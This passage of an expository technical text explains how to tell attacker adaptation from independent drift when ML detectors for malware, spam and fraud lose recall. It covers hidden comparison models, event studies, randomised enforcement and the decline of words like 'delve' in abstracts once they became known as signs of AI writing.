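| Shared population | 67% | 33% | 0% | New period | 75% |
| New attacks | 40% | 40% | 20% | New period | 56% |

Only five of the 30 points lost are due to lower recall within types. The last step, from 75% to 56%, combines the arrival of type C with a further shift towards type B. If the new attacks had been split evenly between types A and B, recall would have been 67.5%, so type C accounts for 11.5 of these 19 points. Cai and colleagues caution that the boundary between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to add them together.

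If type C had replaced types A and B entirely, there would be no shared population and the method would not produce a result. It becomes unreliable well before that. If types A and B made up only 2% of the new attacks, the middle term would apply only to that 2% and would probably be estimated from very few labels. Overlap can also disappear for trivial reasons when the analyst compares raw features. If every new app contains the latest version of some library, the second classifier can separate the periods almost perfectly, even if the attacks are otherwise the same. Leaving out such features restores the overlap, but the analyst then has to decide which differences are trivial.

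### Attribution with a causal graph

An analyst may want to divide the loss among more than two causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) does this with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences. The graph splits the data into pieces that can each change, such as the age distribution of hospital patients and the relation between age and blood pressure.

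Zhang and colleagues show that the same fall in performance can call for different attributions depending on which way the arrows in the causal graph point. A malware author decides to write malware and chooses the app's features accordingly, so the arrow goes from the label to the features, and the possible sources of the fall are changes in the prevalence of malware and in the distribution of features within each class. When reviewers judge an advert against a policy, its content determines the label, so the arrow goes from the features to the label, and the possible sources are changes in the mix of adverts and in how their content relates to their labels. Observational data generally can't show which graph is right, so choosing one requires knowing how the data came about.

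Once the analyst has a graph, each piece can take its old or new form. The analyst estimates the model's performance for every combination by reweighting the old data. A piece's contribution is the average change in performance when it switches from old to new, taken over every order in which the pieces could switch. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The contributions add up to the total change, and a piece that didn't change contributes nothing.

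With two pieces, such as the shares of attack types and how attacks look within each type, there are two possible orders. Averaging the results from both gives exactly the formula with averaged weights. Ten pieces have 1,024 combinations, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for large graphs.

They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which they trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and applied in the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known difference. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

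This approach requires a correct causal graph and measurements of every variable in it. It also requires that anything in the new data could have occurred in the old data. A new malware family violates that condition, and reweighting old attacks can't account for it. Cai and colleagues' method can handle a new family as long as some old ones survive, because its last step includes inputs from outside the shared population. An analyst who prefers the causal graph could first calculate the loss from new families, then apply the graph to the rest.

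In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) divide a performance loss among individual variables without a full causal graph, though the analyst must still assume something about how each variable shifted. They note that economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain income gaps between groups.

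### Why the mix changed

As in the earlier example of crude and careful attacks, the formula gives the same answer whether type A's senders gave up because the detector blocked them or for some unrelated reason. An analyst therefore can't assume that the 13.5 points of composition change arose independently of the detector.

A fall in recall within a type is just as ambiguous. Airpush began as an advertising library that many developers built into their apps. Antivirus products flag apps with its older versions, partly because those versions show adverts in a way that Google forbids. If the library's makers updated it for commercial reasons, the features an old detector uses would change in every app that adopted the new version. A malware author who rewrote an app to avoid detection could produce a similar change.

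Chow and colleagues never deployed their base model, so the developers of Dnotua and Airpush can't have been reacting to it. If a company found the same two families behind the decline of a live detector, Dnotua might be an unrelated campaign, or its developers might have designed it after the detector blocked their earlier apps. Sethi and Kantardzic's definition of adversarial drift requires the change to depend on the detector, and sorting attacks into finer types can't establish that. The company would need to compare attackers who had faced the detector's decisions with attackers who hadn't.

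## What traces does attacker adaptation leave?

Attackers who adapt to a detector have to learn something about its decisions and then change their attacks in response. Both steps can leave traces in the data, but each trace can also appear when nobody is reacting to this detector.

### Change in malicious inputs only

Attackers control only their own inputs, so if they rewrite their attacks, malicious inputs should change while benign ones stay the same. A new version of Android changes both malicious and benign apps.

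To check this, an analyst can train one classifier to tell January's malicious inputs from June's, and another to do the same for benign inputs. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the two months apart. An AUC of 0.85 for malicious inputs and 0.55 for benign ones would suggest that most of the change was in the attacks. Both comparisons should use the same number of inputs, because benign inputs are far more plentiful and classifiers trained on more data can detect smaller changes.

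The benign labels should come from an audit. Otherwise, attacks the detector missed in June may be labeled benign and make the benign class seem to change.

Even with good labels, a change in only the malicious inputs is weak evidence of adaptation, because a new malware family has the same effect. This pattern can also be missing when attackers are adapting, if benign inputs are changing as much as Android apps have.

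### Scores just below the threshold

In Dalvi and colleagues' game, which penalizes attackers for every alteration, they change an attack only enough to evade the detector. If real attackers do the same, their attacks' scores should cluster just below the detector's threshold.

The analyst can count malicious inputs in two narrow score bands, one just above the detection threshold and one just below it. Ordinary drift usually moves scores smoothly, so both counts should rise or fall together. Attacker adaptation should instead shift inputs from the upper band to the lower one.

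| Attacks scoring | At launch | After smooth drift | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 300 | 500 | 150 |
| Just below the threshold | 200 | 450 | 900 |

The lower count has to come from an audit. If reviewers mostly check borderline inputs, most of the misses they find will be borderline, even if most misses are not.

The choice of threshold can also create a cluster of spam scores just below it. Suppose a team set the threshold just above the usual scores of newsletters to avoid false alarms. Spam that resembles newsletters would have scored just below the threshold from the first day. If that kind of spam becomes more common, the cluster grows even though no spammer has rewritten anything.

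The absence of a cluster near the boundary isn't strong evidence against adaptation either. In simulations by Sethi and Kantardzic, attackers discard any attempt they expect to be borderline, so their remaining attacks don't gather there.

### Repeated near-identical submissions

Attackers who can't see inside a detector may learn about it by trial and error. The logs would then contain series of similar inputs from linked accounts, such as those that share a device or a payment card. *Trident* (Saul, Chia et al., 2026), a study of Windows malware detection, cites earlier research which found that malware developers often upload early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no product flags them.

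A series of attempts that ends when one gets through isn't good evidence of attacker adaptation, because customers whose cards are declined also retry until a payment succeeds. The scores of the failed attempts are more informative. If the variations are random, the second flagged attempt should score lower than the first in about half of all series. In 60 series, that would be about 30, with a standard deviation of about four, so a lower second score in 45 of them would be unlikely to occur by chance.

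The analyst should include only series of near-identical inputs that reviewers have confirmed as malicious, because honest customers who correct a mistyped address may also lower their fraud scores. Fraudsters correct typing mistakes too, so falling scores don't always mean that someone is studying the detector, even in a confirmed series. Spam software that automatically varies every message also produces near-identical inputs, but their scores should have no consistent trend.

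Probing can be hard to notice in measurements such as accuracy. Sethi and Kantardzic set the share of probes at 5% while their simulated attackers were exploring, and the detector's accuracy barely fell. The defender may see no probes at all if attackers test on a public scanning service, though the attackers are then adapting to the products on that service.

### Losses on the features that the detector uses

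Attackers can learn from a detector's verdicts only about the features that affect those verdicts. Attackers who learn this way should therefore change those features and have no particular reason to change others, even ones that are just as useful for recognising attacks.

An analyst can look for this pattern by training a second model on the same data as the detector, but with features the detector ignores. Both models should start with similar recall at the same false positive rate. If the detector's recall later falls from 90% to 60% while the second model's falls only from 90% to 88%, the loss is concentrated in the features attackers could learn about.

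This comparison can mislead if one set of features would have aged faster anyway. Saul and colleagues used programs from September 2019 to September 2020, training on the first month and testing on the other twelve. The F1 of a decision-tree model with static features fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over a year. Trident, their own system, stayed at 0.975. It takes a majority vote of the static model, a set of rules about what programs do in a sandbox, and a language model that reads the sandbox reports.

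Saul and colleagues found that difference in old programs, whose authors can't have been reacting to the model, so the same difference on a live system wouldn't prove that malware authors had learned which static features the detector used. Malware authors change the surface of a file whenever they repackage it, and some were probably trying to evade other products. Changing what a program does is harder, because the malware still has to work. Trident may also have had an unfair advantage, since the language model that wrote its rules came out long after this malware and could have been trained on information about it.

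### Predict-Detect

Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect avoids some of this problem by splitting one set of features between two models of similar quality. The Prediction model makes the decisions. The Detection model scores the same inputs, but only the team sees its results.

In their example, legitimate inputs have the value 1 for two features, and malicious inputs have the value 0 for both. If the detector uses both features, attackers can learn to set both to 1, making their inputs identical to legitimate ones. If it uses only the first, attackers can't learn from its verdicts that the second matters. Attackers who change only the first feature get past this detector, called the Prediction model, but a hidden model that uses the second still recognises them.

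With real data, the method works as follows:

1. The team ranks the features by how well each one separates the two classes in the training data, then deals them out alternately, so that each model gets a similar share of the useful ones.
2. It trains both models. In each model's training data, it replaces the other model's features with a constant, so that the model learns to ignore them.
3. Cross-validation gives the normal rate of disagreement between the two models.
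4. Once the system is live, it monitors disagreement in the way that MD3, the alarm described earlier, monitors margin density. In the main experiments, it raised an alarm when the running average moved more than three standard deviations from normal.
5. After an alarm, people label the next batch of inputs, and the team retrains both models on it if accuracy has fallen too.

When the team retrains, it can keep the same division of features or divide them again. Dividing them again usually gives better models, because the most useful features may have changed. But it also moves some hidden features into the Prediction model, where attackers can begin to learn about them.

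Keeping half the features out of the Prediction model lowers its accuracy, though often not by much. Sethi and Kantardzic split the features of five security datasets into two halves. On four of the datasets, a model trained on the weaker half was between 0.1 and 1 percentage points less accurate than a model with all the features. On the fifth, which covered phishing websites, the difference was 4.2 points.

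The tests of Predict-Detect used artificial data, phishing websites, handwritten digits, and the mouse movements of people and bots solving CAPTCHAs. Each stream had 100,000 inputs and five rounds of attack. In every round, simulated attackers probed the current model and then sent inputs designed to get past it. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream. The last column is for a system that receives a correct label for every input.

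| Dataset | Never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same division | Predict-Detect, new division | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 55.1% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| CAPTCHA | 54.8% | 54.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Phishing websites | 50.7% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 52.9% | 73.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% | 95.0% |

Predict-Detect needed labels for under 6% of inputs on average. The version that kept the same division used 5% to 7%, and the version with a new division used 5%. These shares depend on how often Sethi and Kantardzic chose to attack. Each alarm required 1,000 labels, or 1% of the stream, so five correct alarms required labels for 5%. The same five alarms in a stream of a million inputs would have required labels for 0.5%.

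Half of the inputs in these streams were malicious, which makes growing disagreement much easier to see. Suppose the models normally disagree on 5% of inputs and only 1% of inputs are attacks. A batch of 1,000 would then have about 50 disagreements, and that count would typically vary by about seven. Even if all ten attacks got past the Prediction model and the Detection model caught nine of them, they would add at most nine disagreements, which is only slightly more than the normal variation.

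When attacks are rare, labelling the inputs on which the models disagree still helps find them. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on artificial data with 5% malicious inputs and a more sensitive alarm. After each alarm, reviewers labelled 25 of the next 500 inputs. When up to half of the 25 were inputs on which the models disagreed, 48% of the labelled inputs were malicious and the F1 over the whole stream was 0.84, compared with 4% and 0.66 when the 25 were chosen at random.

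All the attacks were simulated, and the benign inputs came from the same collection throughout. The experiments included no new attack type and no change in honest behaviour that could have raised a misleading alarm. They therefore show that Predict-Detect can detect this kind of adaptation, but they don't test whether it can tell adaptation from independent change.

The direction of the disagreements may help with that. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, each model starts with 90% recall, and the models' mistakes are independent.

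| Attacks flagged by | At launch | Attackers evade the Prediction model | New attack type weakens both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 810 | 450 | 250 |
| Only the Prediction model | 90 | 50 | 250 |
| Only the Detection model | 90 | 450 | 250 |
| Neither model | 10 | 50 | 250 |

The models disagree on 500 attacks in both later cases, so the alarm responds the same way to both. But in the middle case, nearly all the disagreements are attacks that only the hidden model catches, while in the last case they are evenly divided between the two models. The team needs labels to see the difference, including labels from an audit of inputs that neither model flags.

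An independent change could still produce a lopsided result by chance, if it mostly affected the Prediction model's features. But because the team divided the features evenly between the two models, such a change should be about as likely to affect the hidden model more.

### Why did "delve" become rarer?

ChatGPT used the word "delve" so often that people began to treat it as a sign of AI-written text. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 million biomedical abstracts. In the first half of 2024, the share of abstracts containing "delves" was 28 times what its earlier trend predicted.

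In March and April 2024, several research groups published lists of words that ChatGPT favours. A reader who becomes suspicious on seeing these words is using a crude detector. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) tracked such words monthly in about 1.3 million arXiv abstracts. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours but which had attracted less attention, kept rising.

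Geng and Trotta conclude that some authors were removing the well-known words or choosing chatbot outputs without them. Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) had also noticed the decline of "delve" and suggested that newer language models might use other words more often. In detector terms, removing the words because of the lists would be adaptation, while a change of model made for other reasons would be independent change.

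A fall in chatbot use is an unlikely explanation. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that the share of biomedical abstracts written or edited with a language model rose from 9% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. Their method assumes that human word use would have continued to follow a linear trend. They acknowledge that people may now be avoiding or copying chatbot words, and that it is unclear which effect is stronger.

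The timing suggests that authors contributed to the decline, at least at first. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, after the decline had begun, and Geng and Trotta argue that a new model's effect on abstracts would have appeared even later. GPT-4o therefore can't have caused the first drop, but other models were changing too. Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3 Haiku in mid-March.

Newer models do use the words less. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite the same 2,000 abstracts, all written before ChatGPT came out. The newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate". Since every model received the same abstracts and instructions, changes in authors' habits can't explain this difference.

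Some other words rose and fell in ways that fit a change of models. In real abstracts, "furthermore" became much more common and then fell back close to its earlier trend, although it isn't among the words that Geng and Trotta list as publicised in spring 2024. Geng and colleagues found that most models favour it but GPT-5 nano doesn't. "Together" became less common and then more common, which they attribute to opposite preferences in older and newer models.

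Such preferences can change a lot between model generations. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that two recent GPT models used "rather than" in every paper they wrote, while GPT-4o used it no more than authors did in 2019. GPT-4o's papers were far shorter than requested, which gave it fewer chances to use the phrase.

Annual counts don't help date the change. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, report that the share of papers containing "delve" in the Dimensions database rose from 0.46% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2024. This is consistent with the monthly decline, because the 2024 total includes the first-quarter peak and papers written earlier. In OpenAlex, which often dates a paper by its first preprint, the words that Kousha and Thelwall tracked became more common in 2023 but not in 2024.

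To separate the explanations, researchers would need words for which they make different predictions.

| | Newer models use the word less | Newer models use it as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| Publicised as a sign of AI | Both explanations predict a decline | Only avoidance by authors predicts a decline |
| Not publicised | Only a change of models predicts a decline | Neither explanation predicts a decline |

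"Delve" and "intricate" are both in the top left cell, so their long decline fits either explanation. Most likely, authors started the decline in April 2024 and newer models then added to it, but the counts don't show how much each contributed. Comparing chatbots' drafts with the submitted abstracts would show how often authors removed the words.

The two causes may not be separate. If AI companies trained their models to avoid "delve" because people complained about it, the change of models was also a response to the publicity.

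Words that chatbots underuse may stay useful to a detector for longer than words they overuse. "Is" and "are" continued to decline in abstracts after the lists appeared. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, points out that writers can replace a suspicious word more easily than they can add missing ones naturally.

### Combining the signs

A team can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a sign should change its mind. Suppose it starts with a 30% probability that attackers are adapting, perhaps because adaptation explained three of its last ten losses of recall. The odds are 3 to 7. It then finds that the hidden model catches most of the attacks that the Prediction model now misses. If this happens in 75% of cases of adaptation and 25% of other cases, it is three times as likely under adaptation. The odds become

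(3/7) × (0.75/0.25) = 9/7,

which is a probability of 56%.

The ratio of three is a judgement, so the team should try other values. A ratio of two would give 46%, and a ratio of five would give 68%. The team should also count signs it looked for and didn't find. With the same figures, not finding this sign would divide the odds of adaptation by three and lower its probability to 12.5%.

The ratios for several signs can be multiplied together only if the signs are independent, both when attackers are adapting and when they aren't. Suppose the team also finds that the detector has lost recall on the features it uses but not on those it ignores, and gives this sign a ratio of three too. Multiplying would raise the probability to 79%. But the hidden model uses only features that the detector ignores, so the team has mostly measured the same thing twice.

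The ratio for the second sign should therefore be calculated only for cases where the first has already appeared. If the second sign appears in 90% of those cases when attackers have adapted and 80% when they haven't, its ratio is only 1.125, and the probability of adaptation rises from 56% to 59%.

Signs that measure different things can also have the same cause. A new spam campaign, written by people who have never encountered the filter, could change only malicious inputs, score just below the threshold and arrive as thousands of near-identical messages from linked accounts. A team that treated these as three independent pieces of evidence could become almost certain of adaptation because of one campaign that wasn't a response to the filter.

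The same caution applies to published evidence. Gray also writes that authors stopped using the publicised words in spring 2024, but he cites Geng and Trotta for this, so his statement is not further evidence that they are right.

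## How can the detector's own effect on attackers be measured?

Scores that cluster just below a threshold can be evidence that attackers have adapted, but they don't measure how much. To measure that, a team has to estimate what attackers would have sent if it hadn't enforced the detector's decisions. The team has an advantage over an outside researcher because it chooses when, where and against whom to enforce them.

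### Attacks that arrive and attacks that would have arrived

The loss from adaptation, R*ₜ − Rₜ, is the frozen model's recall on the attacks that would have arrived without enforcement minus its recall on the attacks that did arrive. The two sets can differ in number as well as content.

Suppose 10,000 attacks would arrive in a month without enforcement, and the model would flag 8,200 of them. With enforcement, some senders abandon 3,000 of those 8,200 attacks, and others rewrite 300 so that the model misses them.

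| | No enforcement | Some attackers give up | Others also rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Flagged | 8,200 | 5,200 | 4,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| Recall | 82% | 74% | 70% |

Enforcement lowered recall by 12 points, but nearly eight of those points came from attackers who gave up, which is what the team wanted. All 10,000 attacks would have got through without enforcement, compared with 2,100 with it. A large effect on recall is therefore not a reason to switch the detector off, and a team should report it alongside the number of attacks that got through.

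Retries can raise measured recall, because an attacker who resubmits a blocked message 20 times adds 20 flagged attacks to the count. Counting each series of retries once helps correct for this.

The team also has to define "without enforcement". Other defences would normally still be running, including any older detector that the new one replaces, so the measured effect is that of the new detector compared with the old one.

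In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for the general problem of models whose predictions change the data they later receive. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. Attacker adaptation is the malicious part of performative drift, which is the drift a model itself causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* calls drift from all other sources intrinsic drift.

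Much of the theory concerns where repeated retraining leads. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining wouldn't change it. Earlier work showed that retraining reaches a stable point when the model's influence on the data is small. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that suitably regularised retraining also converges when the influence is very large, as long as some part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model. These results help explain whether retraining will settle down, but a team can't use them to measure how much of last year's recall loss its detector caused.

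### A hidden comparison model

One way to estimate R*ₜ is to run a comparison model, which scores the same inputs as the detector but whose decisions nobody enforces or shows to users. The design works as follows:

1. The team trains both models on data up to the same date, sets their thresholds to give the same false positive rate, and freezes them.
2. It enforces one model's decisions and only records the other's scores. If reviewers started to remove inputs because the comparison model had flagged them, attackers would get feedback on that model too.
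3. Shortly after launch and again later, the team draws one audit sample from all inputs, whatever either model decided, and calculates both models' recall on the same labelled attacks.

| | At launch | Later | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Comparison model | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

If the enforced model would also have lost 0.10 without enforcement, its recall would now be 0.80. The remaining 0.20 of its drop in recall is the estimated effect of enforcement. Economists call this calculation difference in differences.

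It depends on two assumptions. Both models must be equally vulnerable to independent change, and the changes that attackers make to evade one must not affect the other. Let d and d′ be the independent losses of the enforced and comparison models, a the enforced model's loss from adaptation, and k the share of that loss that carries over to the comparison model. The estimate is then

(d + a) − (d′ + ka) = (1 − k)a + (d − d′).

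Each row of the next table would produce exactly the recalls above. The figures are percentage points of recall.

| | Independent loss, enforced model | Independent loss, comparison model | Adaptation loss, enforced model | Adaptation loss, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| A fifth of the adaptation carries over | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| The enforced model's features are more fragile | 18 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
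| Some carry-over and more fragile features | 14 | 6 | 16 | 4 |

The estimate is 20 points in every case, although the true effect ranges from 12 to 25. Carry-over makes the estimate too low because the team counts part of the adaptation as independent change. More fragile features in the enforced model make the estimate too high because that model would have lost recall faster even if attackers had ignored it.

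Both errors are hard to avoid at once. If the two models use the same features, nearly every successful evasion will work on both, and the estimate will be close to zero however strongly attackers have reacted. If the models use separate features, as in Predict-Detect, fewer evasions will work on both, but the models are more likely to age at different rates.

Before launch, the team can estimate how differently the two kinds of model age by training both on older archived data and comparing their decay on later data, as in a rolling temporal evaluation. If the kind it plans to enforce usually loses eight points more over the same period, the team can subtract eight points from the estimate of 20. This correction assumes that the past difference still applies, which is less likely if an earlier detector with similar features was already live and attackers were reacting to it.

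A team can also swap the models' roles by retraining both kinds on fresh data and enforcing the kind it previously kept hidden. In the third row of the table, the swap would reverse the eight-point bias, so the new estimate would be 12 − 8 = 4 points. Averaging this with the original estimate of 20 gives the correct effect, 12 points. This works only if attackers react equally strongly to either model, but it has the advantage that one of the models is always blocking attacks.

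Using the same audit sample for both models also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose reviewers find 400 attacks in each audit. At launch, only the enforced model catches 8% of them and only the comparison model catches 6%; later the figures are 5% and 23%. The 95% interval for the effect is about 14 to 26 points. If each recall figure came from a separate sample of 400 attacks, the interval would be about 12 to 28 points. Neither interval accounts for errors from carry-over or unequal ageing, which more labels would not reduce.

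Enforcement can prevent a case from being labelled reliably. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) traces this problem to 1980s research on diagnostic tests, in which statisticians noted that a test result can influence whether a patient gets the biopsy that would give a definitive answer. Similarly, when a bank stops a card payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. If the audit left out stopped payments, it would contain none of the fraud that the enforced model caught, and the comparison would be meaningless. The design therefore suits email and posts, which reviewers can still read after a block, better than card payments.

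### Before and after a release

The same model can also serve as its own comparison in an event study. The team trains and freezes the model, runs it silently for a few weeks, and then starts to enforce its decisions. Attackers can't react to the model before enforcement starts, and there is no reason to expect unrelated changes to begin on that date.

| Weeks from release | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
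|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured recall | 90% | 89% | 88% | 87% | 84% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Earlier trend continued | | | | | 86% | 85% | 84% | 83% |

In this invented example, recall was already falling by a point a week before the release. It fell faster afterward, and by the fourth week it was eight points below the earlier trend, a gap that is the estimated effect. The gradual start is plausible, since attackers need time to notice the blocks and find a way around them.

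The analyst needs the silent weeks before the release to measure the model's recall on new attacks. Testing the model on its own training period instead would make the later decline look much too steep.

However, the trend may have been about to change anyway. Teams often rush out a new model during an attack wave, and the wave may grow or end in the following weeks for unrelated reasons. Releasing models on a fixed schedule largely avoids this problem. The team should also avoid changing anything else on the same day, such as the sign-up rules or the threshold.

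Averaging the results of several releases, lined up by release date, is better than relying on one. The team can also repeat the calculation for dates when it released nothing. If two out of 40 such dates produce a gap of eight points or more, a gap that large arises about 5% of the time without any release.

Measuring recall every week requires auditing many inputs. The monthly audits of 10,000 inputs described earlier measured recall only to within about four to six points, so a team that could audit only that many inputs could not have detected the two-point gap in the first week. It might still detect an eight-point gap by averaging over several releases.

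### Enforcing the detector in some places first

A staggered rollout lets the team compare regions with and without enforcement on the same dates. The team scores inputs with one frozen model everywhere but enforces its decisions in some regions earlier than in others. If recall was the same everywhere at launch and is now 70% where enforcement has begun and 82% where it hasn't, the estimated effect of enforcement is a 12-point drop in recall. Both figures come from the same model, so differences between models' features can't distort the result.

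Regions that start early may still differ from those that start late, because teams tend to begin where attacks are worst, and attacks there may also change fastest. Choosing the order at random removes this bias on average. The analyst should compare regions where enforcement has just begun with regions still waiting, not with those that joined months ago. Attackers in the older regions may still be adapting, which would make the effect in the new ones look smaller than it is, or even reverse its sign. Once the last region joins, no comparison remains, so a team that wants to measure long-run effects needs to leave some region or group out for longer.

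Randomised enforcement takes this further by randomly assigning each unit to enforcement or silent scoring. If the team randomises single messages, a spammer will have some messages blocked and others delivered. Once he rewrites his template, the new version will appear in both groups, and the difference in recall between them will be close to zero. Randomising accounts is better, but one attacker may control thousands, so the team can group accounts that share devices or payment cards and randomise whole clusters.

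Even with clusters, the effect can spread to the group without enforcement if attackers share knowledge. For example, when a developer updates a toolkit in response to blocks in one region, customers in another will soon have the new version. If enforcement causes a 12-point loss in recall and half of that loss spreads to the group without enforcement, the experiment will measure only six points. Randomising by region or language can reduce the spread, since attackers who work in different markets have less contact.

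Attackers may also move instead of adapting, which has the opposite effect on the estimate. Suppose two regions receive 1,000 attacks each, and the model flags 820 in each. After enforcement begins in one region, the senders of 300 flagged attacks switch to the other. Recall falls to 520 out of 700, or 74%, in the region they left and rises to 1,120 out of 1,300, or 86%, in the region they moved to. The regions now differ by 12 points, although nobody has rewritten an attack. If the team enforced the model everywhere, these attackers would have no unenforced region to move to, so the experiment would be a poor guide to the effect of full enforcement.

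Larger units also make the experiment less precise, because attacks within a cluster tend to resemble each other. If m is the number of attacks per cluster and ρ the correlation between the model's results on two attacks from the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 clusters of 200 attacks and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 11, so 4,000 attacks give about as much precision as 365 independent ones. The margin of error for the 12-point difference would be roughly nine points instead of under three. Adding clusters would narrow it far more than adding attacks to each cluster.

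Withholding enforcement from some traffic also exposes users to harm. If a team faces 10,000 attacks a month and exempts 5% of its traffic, a model with 80% recall would have stopped 400 attacks that may now get through. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) gives this harm as a reason for not running such experiments on content moderation, and adds that malicious users could exploit the randomisation. A team can reduce the harm by keeping its older detector running on the exempt traffic, stopping the test early if losses mount, and excluding the most harmful kinds of attack from the test.

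### What platforms have tried

The clearest public experiment took place on Instagram in 2017. It concerned companies that ran their customers' accounts automatically, making them like and follow other users to attract attention in return. Researchers working with Instagram set a daily limit on this activity, based mostly on how active ordinary users were, and divided accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, Instagram blocked follows above the limit immediately in one group, removed them after a day in another, and took no action in a third.

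The services reacted immediately to the blocks by reducing follows to just under the limit, but they didn't react to the delayed removals. Instagram saw the same pattern when it extended the test to 90% of accounts, with a week of delayed removal and then a week of blocking. It then kept blocking likes above the limit for months, and the services eventually moved that activity to other networks, where the rule no longer caught it.

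Both measures applied the same rule and removed the same kind of activity. The main difference was how easily the services could notice them, so the experiment is strong evidence that visible enforcement caused the reaction. But it didn't measure recall. Staying under the limit evades the rule but also reduces the abuse. The later move to other networks fits the definition of adaptation better, but it could affect all of a service's customers, including the group Instagram had left alone. Delayed removal is also acceptable for unwanted follows but not for stolen money.

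Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to study enforcement without withholding it. Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement scores each comment. Above one threshold the system hides the comment, and above a higher one it deletes the comment and warns the user. Comments just below and just above a threshold should be nearly alike except in how the system treats them, so a jump in users' later behaviour at the threshold is probably an effect of the intervention.

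The threshold isn't perfectly strict, because user reports can lead to deletions below it and other systems can prevent deletions above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore calculate

effect = (jump in the later outcome) / (jump in the probability of deletion).

For example, if the probability of deletion rose from 20% to 70% at the threshold and later violations fell by 0.06 per user, a deletion would reduce later violations by 0.12 per user (0.06/0.50).

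The study covered 412 million comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022. Among users without a recent violation, a deletion led to about 0.12 fewer hidden or deleted comments over the next week. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23 such comments, so deletion roughly halved the number. This effect was still significant after four weeks, but a drop in how much these users commented had faded. Hiding comments had no significant effect.

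Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the result as better adherence to the rules, which is plausible for ordinary people who lost their temper. But they count violations by how many comments Facebook's systems hid or deleted, so a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would also appear to break fewer rules. An audit of later comments from both sides of the threshold would show whether users broke fewer rules or the classifier caught a smaller share of the violations.

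The design is also less suitable for skilled attackers, because it relies on people just below the threshold being like those just above it. That fails if attackers adjust their inputs until they score just low enough to avoid a block. The estimate applies only to comments near the threshold, so it is weak evidence about attacks that the detector flags with confidence.

*Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* studies the tests, such as a CAPTCHA or phone confirmation, that social networks often give to suspected fake accounts. It assigns accounts to two versions of a test and compares how many fake and real accounts pass each one. This helps a network choose between versions, but a difference in pass rates in one experiment may come from the design of the tests rather than from attackers adapting. To find out how attackers adapt, the network would have to follow pass rates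 over time in groups that had and hadn't faced the new version.

Comparable experiments on payment fraud, spam filtering and advertising have rarely, if ever, become public. Banks and platforms may well run them, but publishing the results could help attackers. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* reports that no known dataset had been shown to contain performative drift, so researchers developing methods to detect it have to simulate it.

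### Alternating predictions on a checkerboard

In that paper, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues propose a test that replaces the detector's predictions with a fixed pattern. They call it CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, or CB-PDD. It has three stages:

1. The team divides the range of one feature into bands and assigns the predictions "malicious" and "benign" to alternate bands, whatever the inputs look like otherwise. After a set number of inputs, called a trial, it swaps the predictions, and it keeps swapping them after each further trial.
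2. For each trial, it compares the first inputs with the last ones. It calculates how much the density of each class changed where the imposed predictions were right and where they were wrong.
3. It compares the two sets of changes with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values and checks whether those in one set tend to be higher. A p-value below the chosen limit counts as a detection.

If inputs become rarer wherever the current pattern labels them correctly, and this reverses with every swap, the predictions are very probably responsible. Other causes, such as a new version of Android or a police raid, wouldn't follow the team's swapping schedule.

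Gower-Winter and colleagues ran most of their experiments on streams of 100,000 inputs with one feature that ranged from −1 to 1. The pattern had two bands, one for negative values and one for positive values. Each trial lasted 1,000 inputs, the comparison used the first and last 100, and the p-value threshold was 0.01. The inputs came from simulated clusters. In the main tests, a cluster became more common each time one of its inputs received a particular prediction. The researchers repeated each setting 50 times.

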